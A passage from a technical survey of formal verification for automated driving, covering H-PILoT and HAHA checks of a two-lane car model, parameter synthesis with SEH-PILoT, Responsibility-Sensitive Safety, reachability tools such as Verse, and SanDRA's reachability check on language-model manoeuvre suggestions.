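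3. Z3 searches for values that satisfy the result.

H-PILoT (Hierarchical Proving by Instantiation in Local Theory extensions) adds any nil tests the user has left out and checks whether the axioms fit a pattern known to be local (Ihlemann and Sofronie-Stokkermans, *System Description*, 2010). It can also print every step of the reduction so that a user can check the result.

If Z3 finds a solution but neither H-PILoT nor the user has established that the axioms are local, the answer is "unknown". If the axioms are local, H-PILoT translates the solver's values back into the terms of the original question. Ihlemann and Sofronie-Stokkermans stress this ability because SMT solvers alone can't reliably recognize when statements with "for all" have a solution, which is what a designer looking for errors needs to know.

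HAHA can run the checks with or without mode reachability. Without it, the checks on flows, jumps and updates start from any safe state that the mode invariants permit, as in an ordinary test for an inductive invariant. Adding mode reachability restricts the starting states further, so the checks can prove more, but the formulas are longer.

### Three properties, four checks each

Damm and colleagues tested three properties of the two-lane model: that no car is its own front car, the front-car form of the safe distance, and the all-pairs form. They then retested the all-pairs form with an update forced before every jump. The entry condition required every front pointer to be correct and every gap to the front car to be larger than d′.

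The distances in the model were symbols with conditions attached, such as d ≤ D. The researchers had to give other constants numerical values to keep the problems linear because, as Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn recall, the version of Z3 available at the time had difficulty with non-linear constraints.

| Property | Failed without mode reachability | Failed with mode reachability |
|---|---|---|
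| No car is its own front car | None | None |
| Front-car form | Update | None |
| All-pairs form | Flow and jump | Jump |
| All-pairs form, update before every jump | Flow | None |

The next table gives the size and total running time of each check with mode reachability. "Names" are the constants that stand for cars after the reduction. Several names can refer to the same car or to nil, so a counterexample may contain far fewer cars than names.

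| Property | Entry | Flow | Jump | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car is its own front car | 11 names, 0.032 s | 43 names, 0.060 s | 206 names, 2.296 s | 51 names, 0.128 s |
| Front-car form | 11 names, 0.020 s | 43 names, 0.060 s | 206 names, 2.340 s | 51 names, 0.160 s |
| All-pairs form | 9 names, 0.020 s | 33 names, 0.056 s | 191 names, 2.664 s | 39 names, 0.100 s |
| All-pairs form, update before every jump | 9 names, 0.028 s | 33 names, 0.050 s | 215 names, 4.928 s | 39 names, 0.092 s |

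All four checks together take between 2.5 and 5.1 seconds per property, and the jump check accounts for more than 90% of that. Mode reachability makes the jump check much slower because it adds a flow before the jump to the formula. For the front-car form, the check goes from 0.480 seconds with 141 names to 2.340 seconds with 206 names when HAHA includes mode reachability.

Most of the running time goes into the reduction. In the slowest check, H-PILoT takes 4.784 seconds to produce the formula and Z3 takes 0.144 seconds to show that it has no solution. The complexity results might suggest the opposite, since the reduction takes polynomial time and the solving could take exponential time. Improvements to H-PILoT had already made the checks about ten times faster than in the version of the experiment published in 2015.

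### The car between the side sensors

The failed jump check surprised Damm and colleagues. Only a lane change could have caused the failure, and a car may change lanes only if its front car is close and the cars given by back, sidefront and sideback are far enough away. To find the cause, they simplified the counterexample that H-PILoT returned. It showed a car between sidefront and sideback that neither pointer pointed to.

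The four-car example can reproduce this. Car A is on lane 1 at 0 metres with B 30 metres ahead, and C and E are on lane 2 at −40 and 60 metres. If a car X is added on lane 2 at 5 metres but A's side pointers still refer to C and E, A's guard, with D′ = 35 and d′ = 25, remains true because none of its conditions involves X.

Before the jump, all pairs of cars are safe. The gaps in lane 2 are 45 and 55 metres, and X is no danger to A because they are in different lanes. A then moves to lane 2 and is 5 metres behind X, which is less than the safe distance of 20 metres.

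The entry condition allows this starting state. Damm and colleagues explain that it does not require the sensors to be set correctly. The condition they print does require this of the front pointer, but it omits sidefront and sideback, on which a safe lane change depends. In the example, all front pointers can be correct and all gaps are larger than 25 metres, so the state satisfies the entry condition even though sidefront(A) is wrong.

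The model can reach this state from a start in which every pointer is correct. In that run, X begins on lane 1 between A and B, and changes to lane 2 two seconds before A does.

| Car | Lane after X's change | Position at X's change | Speed | Position two seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −62 m | 31 m/s | 0 m |
| B | 1 | −8 m | 19 m/s | 30 m |
| X | 2 | −35 m | 20 m/s | 5 m |
| C | 2 | −80 m | 20 m/s | −40 m |
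| E | 2 | 20 m | 20 m/s | 60 m |

X may change lanes because B is 27 metres ahead, A is 27 metres behind, and C and E are 45 and 55 metres away. A then refreshes its front pointer, which now points to B, but doesn't refresh its side pointers. The model allows this because each pointer has its own clock. A gains on X, which is in the other lane, for two seconds and then changes lanes too. If the clock for sidefront(A) had a limit of 0.1 seconds, A would have gained only 1.1 metres on X before detecting X.

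Updating the pointers immediately before every lane change fixes the problem. In the example, sidefront(A) then gives X, which is only 5 metres ahead, so the guard is false and A stays on lane 1. With this addition, the jump check for the all-pairs form succeeds. Damm and colleagues compare the update to a human driver checking the surroundings again just before changing lanes.

### The same danger in the front-car form

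The front-car form passes the jump check even without the repair, but only because a lane change can't make the form false, however close the car comes to another one. The form compares each car's position with that of the car its front pointer gives, and a lane change alters neither positions nor pointers.

The error appears at the next update instead. Without mode reachability, HAHA found an update that violates the front-car form. Damm and colleagues illustrate this with cars 7 and 5. Suppose that car 7's front pointer refers to a car 50 metres ahead, while car 5 is only 8 metres ahead in the same lane. The front-car form is true before the update because car 7 is 50 metres behind the car its pointer refers to. The update correctly changes the pointer to car 5, which makes the front-car form false even though the two cars were just as close before.

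With mode reachability, the entry condition excludes this case. If front(7) is correct at the start of the flow and more than d′ away, no other car can be between it and car 7, and the mode invariants keep the two cars in order during the flow. The update therefore has nothing to correct.

The all-pairs form has the opposite pattern. It doesn't use pointers, so updating them can't make it false, but a lane change can. Without mode reachability, the flow check fails because a car with an outdated front pointer adjusts its speed to the wrong car and can come too close to the car actually ahead.

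### What the successful checks leave open

For the front-car form, all four checks succeed with mode reachability, and Damm and colleagues conclude that the property holds in all runs. That conclusion also requires the entry condition to be exhaustive. HAHA can test this, but the published table doesn't include the test. In the model as printed, the condition isn't exhaustive, because a lane change leaves some front pointers outdated.

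In the run with X, A is 5 metres behind X after its own lane change, but front(A) still points to B, 30 metres ahead. A may therefore switch to fall-back mode, which has no minimum gap. When A then updates its front pointer to X, the front-car form is false. The four checks miss this run because they begin in states with correct front pointers, which the run has left.

The all-pairs form with an update before every jump needs a similar addition. In the original four-car example, without X, C's front pointer still points to E after A has changed lanes to a position 40 metres ahead of C. If B and A stand still and C drives at the permitted 100 metres per second, C is 15 metres behind A after 0.25 seconds. An update before the lane change can't prevent this, because C's pointer is still correct then. The affected cars must also refresh their pointers after the change. Damm and colleagues mention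 runs with updates both before and after lane changes, but the experiment forces only the update before.

The experiment is good evidence that the tool chain works on single steps. Within seconds, the tool chain found an error that the model's designers had overlooked, and the counterexample was specific enough to suggest a repair. The experiment is weaker evidence about running time, because all the published times are for one model with two lanes, two modes and four pointers per car. Damm and colleagues also applied HAHA to examples from the benchmark suite of Passel, a prototype by Johnson and Mitra, and formally describe several of them, but they report no running times for these examples.

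The times also give little basis for predicting how long a larger model would take to check. The number of names alone doesn't determine them. Without mode reachability, the jump check for the all-pairs form takes 0.740 seconds with 131 names, and 2.310 seconds with 155 names once HAHA includes the forced update. A third lane would add side pointers, and so more expressions to substitute in every rule. It would also require checks on pairs of lane changes.

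## Computing safe distances instead of guessing them, 2018 to 2025

HAHA checks a design after the designer has chosen its numbers, or at least some conditions on them. If a check fails, HAHA returns one dangerous traffic situation, and the designer still has to guess which distance to change and by how much. In parameter synthesis, the designer instead leaves distances and speeds open as parameters, and a program computes the conditions on them under which the system is safe. Fribourg and Kühne, in *Parametric verification and test coverage for hybrid automata using the inverse method*, describe this as a common problem, the "good parameters problem", and extend a method for timed automata to hybrid automata in order to solve it.

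According to Peuter and colleagues, most such work treats the parameters as constants. Constants aren't enough when a lorry needs more room than a small car, because an unlimited number of vehicles would require an unlimited number of constants. The parameter has to be a function d(i) that gives each car i its own distance. Peuter and colleagues trace their method for handling such functions to earlier work on train controllers.

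### Eliminating a variable

Suppose a car may change lanes if its new front car is more than d_change ahead, and the safe distance is d_safe. The rule is dangerous if it allows a gap that is too small:

there is a number g with g > d_change and g < d_safe.

Such a number exists exactly when d_change < d_safe, a condition that no longer contains g. The rule is safe when this condition is false, that is, when d_change ≥ d_safe.

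This step is an instance of quantifier elimination, which the proofs about braking cars also used. Quantifier elimination replaces a formula containing "there is" or "for all" with an equivalent one that contains neither. For example, "there is a real x with x² + px + q = 0" is equivalent to p² ≥ 4q. A theory allows quantifier elimination if every formula has such an equivalent, as in real arithmetic with or without multiplication.

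For linear inequalities, the simplest way to eliminate a variable is the method used for g, which requires every lower bound on the variable to be below every upper bound. The results can become long because each lower bound is paired with each upper bound, so ten of each give 100 new inequalities. If half of those are lower bounds on the next variable and half are upper bounds, eliminating it gives 2,500. Many of them are redundant, but a program has to identify which.

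### Eliminating a function

Quantifier elimination cannot directly remove a function such as pos, which has a value for each of an unlimited number of cars. Sofronie-Stokkermans's *On Interpolation and Symbol Elimination in Theory Extensions* (2017, journal version 2018) gives a method for removing such functions, called symbol elimination. The method uses local theory extensions, where finitely many substitutions are enough, so only finitely many function values remain.

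Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn illustrate the method with a level L(x) that must not rise above a limit. For cars, L(i) could be the gap ahead of car i in a platoon, and the limit l_max could be the range of its radio. In t seconds the gap changes by at least m(i)·t and at most M(i)·t, where negative values mean that it shrinks. The functions m and M are the parameters. A violation occurs if the gap ahead of some car c is at most l_max before a flow and exceeds l_max afterwards.

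1. Instantiate. Substitute c into the rules about every car.
2. Purify. Replace each function value with a name: u for the old gap, w for the new one, p for m(c) and q for M(c). This gives u + p·t ≤ w ≤ u + q·t, with t > 0, u ≤ l_max and w > l_max.
3. Eliminate. Keep p and q, which represent parameters, and remove t, u and w. Suitable values for these three exist exactly when p ≤ q and q > 0.
4. Negate. There is no violation if p > q or q ≤ 0.
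5. Generalize. Put m(c) and M(c) back. Since c could be any car, the condition is: for every car i, m(i) > M(i) or M(i) ≤ 0.

The first alternative describes contradictory bounds, which no car can satisfy. If the designer assumes that m(i) ≤ M(i), the condition reduces to M(i) ≤ 0, so no gap may ever grow. The condition is this strict because the check starts from any state that satisfies the property, including one in which the gap is already at the limit.

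The parameters can also be entire formulas for a safe distance. Peuter and Sofronie-Stokkermans (2019), in *On Invariant Synthesis for Parametric Systems*, consider a function g that equals f up to a threshold c and h above it, and compute when g never decreases. Let g be the distance a controller keeps at a given speed. Elimination finds three possible kinds of counterexample, and negating them gives three conditions:

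- f never decreases up to c.
- h never decreases above c.
- f(x) ≤ h(y) whenever x ≤ c < y.

If f(v) = 2v, h(v) = v + 10 and c is 14 metres per second, the third condition fails. The controller keeps 28 metres at 14 metres per second but only 25 at 15.

### When the condition is the weakest

A condition that is far too strict would also guarantee safety. Requiring d_change ≥ 2·d_safe prevents every dangerous lane change, but it forbids many harmless ones too. The computed condition is the weakest if every other condition that also has the form "for all cars", concerns the same parameters and excludes the violation implies it. Symbol elimination guarantees this if

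- the base theory allows quantifier elimination,
- every partly defined function that satisfies the axioms where it is defined can be completed without adding new objects, and
- the axioms contain no nested functions, and every variable in them is the argument of some new function.

The last requirement can be met partly by changing the notation. The property about pos(front(i)) contains a nested function, so Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn rewrite it as "for all i and j, if front(i) = j, then pos(j) − pos(i) ≥ d_safe".

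If one of the requirements fails, the computed condition still guarantees safety, but it may be stricter than necessary because an additional substitution might have ruled out some of the supposed counterexamples.

Peuter and Sofronie-Stokkermans also found a way to shorten the formulas when the designer already knows some conditions on the parameters. The program can leave these conditions out of the elimination and add them back afterwards. Under similar requirements, the result is still the weakest condition that includes the known ones.

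### Strengthening a property that is not inductive

Sometimes the numbers are fine, and the property is true in every run, but it isn't inductive. The designer then needs a stronger property, not other distances. Peuter and Sofronie-Stokkermans compute one by applying symbol elimination in a loop:

1. Take the desired property as the first candidate.
2. If some starting state violates the candidate, stop and report that no suitable invariant exists.
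3. If every step preserves the candidate, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, describe the states from which one step violates the candidate, eliminate all symbols for values after the step, and negate the result. Add this condition to the candidate and return to step 2.

An example is the property g ≥ 20 for the earlier follower with gap g, whose closing speed c drops by 1 every second. The first round adds g − c ≥ 20, which means the gap will still be large enough one second later. Each further round extends this check by another second. If c is never more than 4, the candidate is inductive after four rounds and equivalent to the invariant g − c(c + 1)/2 ≥ 20. If c has no upper limit, the loop never ends, because a higher closing speed always requires another round. The loop only lists cases of c(c + 1)/2 and does not find the general formula, which a person can.

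When the loop does stop, its answer is correct. Suppose there is an inductive invariant J that has the form "for all", uses only the permitted symbols and implies the desired property. J implies the first candidate. If J implies the current candidate, no step from a state satisfying J can violate that candidate. The condition added in step 4 is the weakest one that prevents such violations, so J implies it too. J therefore implies every candidate. If a starting state violates a candidate, it also violates J, which is impossible for an invariant. This argument requires every candidate to have a form for which symbol elimination gives the weakest condition.

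Finding inductive invariants is undecidable in general, so the loop can't always stop. Peuter and Sofronie-Stokkermans prove that, under suitable conditions, the number of variables in each part of the candidate does not grow from round to round. If elimination can produce only finitely many inequalities with that many variables, the loop must end, because each round adds something that the previous candidate did not imply. Conditions that only compare positions produce finitely many inequalities. With arithmetic, elimination can produce new numbers in every round, as it does for the follower.

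The user can also choose which symbols the invariant may contain. In one example, a program repeatedly updates three numbers using a sorted array. Peuter and Sofronie-Stokkermans eliminated everything except the three numbers and obtained the additional condition d₃ ≤ 1, which was enough after one round.

### SEH-PILoT

SEH-PILoT (Symbol Elimination with H-PILoT) automates both tasks. The user writes a file that specifies what to compute, the axioms, which symbols are parameters and what to assume about them. H-PILoT then makes the substitutions and names the function values. A program called Redlog eliminates the quantifiers, and another, SLFQ, can simplify the result. Finally, SEH-PILoT translates the result back into the user's symbols.

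In one test, Peuter and colleagues gave SEH-PILoT a program that adds 1 to every entry of a sorted array and then copies two neighbouring entries into d₁ and d₂. The property d₁ ≤ d₂ is not inductive, so SEH-PILoT strengthened it once, by adding the condition that the array is sorted, and then confirmed the new invariant. This took 0.72 seconds in total.

They also used the tool to compute the safety margins that keep an automaton from switching modes too quickly. For the chemical plant, SEH-PILoT derived a formula for the margin. If each substance flows in at a rate of at most dmax, the inner envelope must end more than 2·dmax·ε below the level at which heating starts.

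The same calculation, done by hand for the two-mode follower, gives a condition on its switching distances. If the gap changes by at most v metres per second, d′ − D′ must be more than v·ε for the dwelling time to exceed ε seconds. For a dwelling time above half a second, the difference must be more than 20 metres at v = 40 and more than 50 metres at v = 100, the model's limit.

### The car examples of 2025

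Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn applied SEH-PILoT to the spatial families of the 2015 model. Distances and speed limits can now both be left unknown, even where an unknown speed is multiplied by an unknown duration, and distances can differ from car to car. In return, their flow test uses a simpler road model that leaves out lanes and assumes every car has another car in front of it.

The parameters of this test are d_safe, v_min, v_max and, for each car, d_appr(i) and d_rec(i), the limits of the two mode invariants. The input consists of these rules:

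- If the gap is at least d_appr(i) at the start of the flow, it doesn't grow and is still at least d_appr(i) at the end. The car drives at v_max at most.
- If the gap is at most d_rec(i) at the start, it doesn't shrink and is still at most d_rec(i) at the end. The car drives at v_min at least.
- At the start, every gap is at least d_safe.
- At the end, the gap of some car i₀ is less than d_safe.

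SEH-PILoT computed the condition that rules out the last line: for every car i,

d_safe ≤ d_appr(i), and either d_appr(i) ≤ d_rec(i) or d_appr(i) = d_safe.

Let d_safe be 20 metres. The other distances in the table are only for illustration.

| d_appr(i) | d_rec(i) | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 60 m | Safe | These are the distances of the earlier two-mode follower |
| 40 m | 60 m | Safe | A lorry could use these on the same road |
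| 15 m | 60 m | Unsafe | From a gap of 70 metres, the car may close in to 15 |
| 40 m | 30 m | Unsafe | At a gap of 35 metres, neither rule applies, so any movement is possible |

The last row depends on how the test describes modes. The test has no separate variable for the mode and applies the rules according to the gap alone. In the 2015 model, a car is always in one of its two modes, and neither mode allows a gap of 35 metres with these numbers. With explicit modes, a check by hand gives only d_safe ≤ d_appr(i). The additional requirement is still useful to a designer whose controller sets its mode from the measured gap, because it reveals a range of gaps the designer forgot to cover.

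The lane-change test uses a simplified lane change that checks only the distance ahead, d_change. SEH-PILoT derived the same condition from the description with pointers and positions as was found by eliminating g by hand.

| Test | Generated condition | Total time | Time in Redlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, own distances for each car | d_safe ≤ d_appr(i), and d_appr(i) ≤ d_rec(i) or d_appr(i) = d_safe | 0.44 s | 0.37 s |
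| Lane change, one distance for all cars | d_change ≥ d_safe | 0.12 s | 0.05 s |
| Lane change, own distance for each car | d_change(i) ≥ d_safe | 0.31 s | 0.05 s |

If d_safe is 20 metres, one car may use a d_change of 20 metres and a lorry may use 35. The condition covers only the distance ahead, although a merging car also needs room behind it. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn say that a more complete description that includes the cars behind can be analyzed in a similar way.

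Their other family is a row of n water tanks, each draining into the next. A tank lets water out only when the water has reached an alarm level, and no tank may overflow. Because one tank's outflow is the next tank's inflow, the condition has to relate neighbouring tanks. Computing this condition took 1.81 seconds.

### Cost and readability

In the 2015 experiment, H-PILoT's substitutions took most of the time. Here, elimination and simplification take most of the time in the flow and tank tests. The times are short, but the inputs are small, with only seven rules and one pair of neighbouring cars in the flow test. The known bound for computing such conditions is exponential.

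Simplification makes the output much shorter. It cut Redlog's result from 31 elementary conditions to 3 for the flow test and from 143 to 25 for the tanks. The user's assumptions reduced the tank result to 16, which is still hard to take in at a glance. Peuter and colleagues call one of their unsimplified results for the chemical plant "really large" and note that non-linear formulas take a long time to eliminate and simplify. In many of their experiments they therefore gave the flow rates fixed values, much as Damm and colleagues had done with speeds.

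For one property of the plant, SEH-PILoT returned four alternative conditions, three of which described negative volumes or a tolerance of zero or less, which no designer would choose. Once the user excludes these, the remaining condition is a simple comparison of two levels. To get a readable answer, the user therefore has to state even obvious facts about the parameters.

### From a condition to a controller

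The conditions for the cars contain no speeds, although v_min and v_max were among the parameters. As in the four checks of 2015, the rules assume that a car leaves approach mode in time, and someone must show separately that the controller can do this.

The flow test cannot compute the gap at which a car must start to fall back, because the switching distances d′ and D′ aren't among its parameters. Quantifier elimination could handle braking, as the condition c² < 2bg for a follower closing in on its leader showed, but the test is limited by linear hybrid automata, which cannot represent gradual changes of speed.

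SEH-PILoT also cannot yet derive conditions for topology updates. The definition of "the closest car ahead" combines "there is a car" with "for all other cars". SEH-PILoT doesn't support this combination for pointers when it generates constraints, although H-PILoT can check it. An important question about the 2015 model, how often a car must refresh its sensors, is therefore still left to guesswork.

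For a single run, one can work it out by hand. In the collision that HAHA's counterexample pointed to, car A was closing in on car X at 11 metres per second, and X had been at least d′ ahead when it changed lanes. If A refreshes its side pointers at least every Δt seconds, it cannot miss X at a dangerous distance as long as

d′ ≥ d_safe + 11·Δt.

With d′ = 25 and d_safe = 20, an interval of up to 0.45 seconds is short enough for that run. A general condition would have to hold for every run and also treat the closing speed as a variable.

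## Realistic vehicles, fixed numbers of cars and real traffic, 2017 to 2026

The conditions that SEH-PILoT computed in 2025 apply to any number of cars, but these cars change speed instantly and all follow the same rules. Other researchers model vehicles that steer and brake gradually, on curved roads or among human drivers. In exchange, most of them fix the number of cars, and some also leave part of the proof out.

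### A rule for one car among human drivers

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out rules that a single automated car can obey in ordinary traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and call their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that test drives can't replace a proof. Human driving leads to about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

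No driving rule can guarantee that a car is never hit, because a car surrounded by others can't stop one of them from hitting it. Avoiding such positions would mean staying off motorways. RSS is therefore designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident.

For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, the minimum distance is

d_min = ρ·v_r + A·ρ²/2 + (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

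or 0 if this is negative. This is the safe gap of 2011 with ρ for the response time. A is again the greatest acceleration, b the rear car's reliable braking and B the front car's hardest braking.

A situation is dangerous if the gap is too small by this formula. From the moment it becomes dangerous, the rear car must respond as follows:

- For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than A.
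- After that it must brake at b or harder for as long as the situation is dangerous.
- If it comes to a stop, it must not start again until the situation is safe.

The proof is by induction over periods of time, each beginning in a safe situation. No collision can happen before the situation becomes dangerous. Once it does, the response keeps the cars apart until the gap is large enough again or the rear car stops. A stopped car may move off only in a safe situation, and the next period begins when it does.

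When many cars are nearby, a car calculates the acceleration limit for each of them and obeys the lowest. This works because every duty is an upper limit on acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. The front car might then have to accelerate and brake at once, much like the car caught between two simultaneous lane changes.

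If every driver follows the RSS rule and stays within its assumptions, no car hits another from behind, however many cars there are. RSS drops the requirement that every car run a verified controller. The guarantee is weaker when other drivers may not comply. A car that follows the rule won't hit the car ahead, provided that car never reverses or brakes harder than B, but another car may still hit it.

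### Gaps in the rule

A driver can't know how hard the car ahead can brake, so B is a guess. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, A = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s².

| Assumed hardest braking of the front car | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| B = 8 m/s² | 77.15 m |
| B = 10 m/s² | 88.4 m |
| No limit, as if the front car were already standing still | 133.4 m |

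If the rear car assumes the front car will brake at no more than B = 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10, the rear car can hit it at more than 10 metres per second. But a very large B requires gaps so long that they would obstruct normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

The formula also requires b to be smaller than B. This condition can fail if regulators set separate values for different vehicles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger b for automated cars because they brake more effectively than human drivers. Suppose a car with b = 8 and almost no response time is travelling at 31.6 metres per second behind a lorry with B = 5 travelling at 25 metres per second. Both need about 62.5 metres to stop, so the formula gives a minimum distance of about 0. But a car 1 metre behind the lorry would close in at 6.6 metres per second and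 hit it within 0.2 seconds. The formula fails here because it compares only the stopping points, and these two vehicles are closest while both are still moving.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule in KeYmaera X, a newer version of the prover used for the highway. They assume b < B, as the original proof does. Their theorems cover two cars, either one behind the other or driving towards each other in one lane. They also proved that if two cars start even slightly closer than the minimum distance, some behaviour that the rule permits ends in a collision. Sideways movement remains open because the same argument doesn't carry over. A car must stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping.

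*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends RSS proofs to intersections. It separates what one can prove about the rules from the assumption that everyone obeys them, and notes that this assumption may be false.

RSS can also supervise an unverified controller. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the unverified controller drives while the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proved response. It returns control once the condition holds with some margin.

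### Regions that contain every future position

RSS needs a formula for the worst case, but there may be none for a car that steers along a curved lane. Reachability analysis instead computes a region that contains every position the car could have at a given time.

Suppose a car is between 0 and 1 metre along the road, drives at 20 to 22 m/s, and may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Half a second later it is between 9 and 12.25 metres. If the region the car ahead could occupy at that time begins at 23 metres, the two can't be in the same place then. A tool must also cover the moments in between, so it computes one region for the whole half second, then continues from where the car could be at the end of that half second.

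The computed region may be too large but never too small, so two cars whose regions don't overlap don't collide. If the regions do overlap, the danger may be real or may come from the approximation.

This method does not require finding an inductive invariant, which saves considerable work, but the result holds only for the cars in the calculation, the starting region and a limited time.

### Verse: several cars on a map

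Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, describe a tool that analyzes several vehicles together. Mitra, one of the co-authors, also worked on the small model theorem of 2012 for networks of any size, but a Verse scenario has a fixed list of vehicles. A user writes it in Python from three kinds of component:

- An agent is a vehicle with its own equations of motion and a decision program. A car might have the modes "cruise", "switch left" and "switch right".
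- A map contains tracks, which are reference paths for the agents, and determines which changes of track are possible. A car in the rightmost lane can't switch right because the map has no track there.
- A sensor returns every reading that its error allows. If another car is at 11 metres and the error is at most 0.5 metres, the readings range from 10.5 to 11.5.

A lane change takes time in this model. In a two-lane example with lanes 4 metres apart, a car that decides to change at the 10-metre mark gets a diagonal path to the 14-metre mark in the other lane. How closely it follows the path depends on its steering.

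Verse translates the scenario into a hybrid automaton. Li and colleagues prove that the runs of the two correspond exactly, so the scenario is safe if and only if the automaton is. Verse then computes a region for a short flow, finds every possible jump from that region, and continues from each result. A jump is possible if any permitted sensor reading satisfies its guard. Verse checks the safety property at every stage and builds only the combinations of modes that the cars reach.

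Only one car jumps at a time in this automaton. Li and colleagues prove that this restriction misses no runs as long as no jump resets a variable that another car observes. As printed, the condition covers positions and speeds but not modes, although the decision program in their example reads which track the other car is on. In the earlier three-lane example of two coupled cars, Verse would move one car first and the other would then stay, so it would miss the run in which both set off at the same instant.

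In the largest scenario, with seven cars on five straight lanes, Verse explored 37 discrete states in 90 seconds on a laptop. A scenario with three cars on an imported road network took 41 seconds. Another three-car scenario was safe on straight lanes, but Verse reported a possible violation when Li and colleagues switched to a curved map, which required changing one line of code.

Adding cars also makes the answer less precise. In one test, the first car of a platoon brakes at 2 m/s², and each of the others starts to brake when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. Li and colleagues compared the smallest gap that Verse could guarantee with the result from JuliaReach, another reachability tool. The true smallest gap is at least 11.5 metres.

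| Cars | Gap guaranteed by Verse | Gap guaranteed by JuliaReach | Time, Verse | Time, JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.13 m | 11.88 m | 1.8 s | 77.5 s |
| 3 | 7.70 m | 11.90 m | 6.2 s | 242.6 s |
| 4 | 4.26 m | 11.97 m | 21.5 s | 446.8 s |

Verse stores a range for each variable but not how the variables depend on one another, so uncertainty about when one car brakes adds to the uncertainty about the next car. Each extra car reduces the distance Verse computes by about 3.4 metres. If that continued, the distance for five cars would be about 0.8 metres, below the 1-metre limit that the test checks, and Verse would raise a false alarm about a safe platoon. A theorem about any number of cars avoids this problem because it never follows a whole line of cars through time.

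Verse removes several simplifications of the 2015 model, including exact sensors, straight lanes, and instant changes of speed and lane. However, it handles only a limited number of cars for a limited time, as does the finite-grid logic of 2026. It also can't express everything in the older model, because a Verse car moves independently of the others during a flow and can react to them only in a jump. Verse therefore can't express the rule that a car in approach mode is at least as fast as the car in front, or a cruise control that continuously adjusts to the car in front.

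### A hundred times faster, without the guarantee

A moving car has a fraction of a second to check its next manoeuvre. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate reachability analysis. Their vehicle model has six variables, including heading, sideways speed and rate of turn. They generated a million training examples with NNV, a conventional tool. The network takes ranges for a car's current state and controls and predicts the ranges of its state one step later.

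A step took 0.10 seconds instead of 10.25 with a single car, and 0.08 seconds instead of 11.66 with a second car ahead of it. Fan and colleagues ran 100 random trials of each scenario, and the network agreed with NNV about safety in all of them. The cars drove at only 4 to 8 metres per second. In another scenario, an automated car changes lanes among five others, but Fan and colleagues show only a picture of one moment and report no times or accuracy.

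Fan and colleagues' method brings a detailed steering model close to real-time use, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A proof needs a region that contains every possible position, and after five steps the network's region covered on average only about 95% of the region computed by NNV in the single-car trials. A collision could lie in the remaining 5%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of wrong judgements, and 100 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Enlarging each region by a proven bound on the network's error would restore the guarantee, but they don't provide such a bound.

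### A language model proposes, a calculation decides

It is still uncommon to apply formal methods to learned components. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers up to 2024 and found only 31 that did so. One way to limit the damage from a learned component is to let it make suggestions that a separate calculation can reject.

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, do this with a large language model:

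1. A program describes the traffic in words, and the language model ranks three manoeuvres. Each combines one of four actions for speed with one of three for the lane, for example "decelerate" and "follow lane".
2. The program translates the manoeuvres into temporal logic, a language for conditions over time, and can add traffic rules.
3. Reachability analysis computes where the car could go while carrying out the first manoeuvre and staying clear of the other vehicles. If no position is left at some point within the planning period, the program rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next.
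4. If it rejects all three, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill.

In one example, a car approaches a junction in Germany after the user has asked it to drive faster. The language model suggests three options in turn: accelerating into the right-hand lane, changing into that lane at constant speed, and slowing down in the current lane. The first two fail because of predicted collisions, and the third passes. When the program also requires compliance with German traffic rules, the third fails too, because the car is already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car then follows the fail-safe plan.

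The guarantee depends on how the program predicts other traffic. A "most likely" prediction assumes other cars keep their current speed. A set-based prediction covers everything they could do within stated limits, including braking. Lin and colleagues compared both with DiLu, a driving system that also uses a language model but has no reachability check. The table gives the share of simulated runs without a collision. The check did not include traffic rules, and each figure comes from 30 runs of about six seconds.

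| Method | 4 lanes, lighter traffic | 4 lanes, dense traffic | 5 lanes, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| SanDRA, most likely prediction | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The check uses regions that are slightly too large, a weakness that the success rates don't reflect. Oversized regions are cautious when testing whether two cars could collide, but this check tests whether the car has any safe way forward, so they can make an impossible manoeuvre look possible. An empty region still proves that a manoeuvre is impossible, but the car may be unable to carry out a manoeuvre even when the region isn't empty. The guarantee therefore depends on finding an actual path within the region, and on the fail-safe plan that the system prepares in parallel.

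The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while a small language model on the local computer took 0.67 seconds and GPT-4o took 5.56. Even testing all 12 combinations of actions in random order was faster than using a language model, so the model doesn't save time, though it can improve the choice of manoeuvre.

SanDRA drops the assumption that a car's decisions come from a known automaton. Its guarantee covers one car, holds only while other cars stay within the predicted limits, and requires a new calculation for every decision. If every car on a road used SanDRA, guaranteeing their safety would still require a separate argument that the cars' predictions about one another are correct.

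### How real cars change lanes

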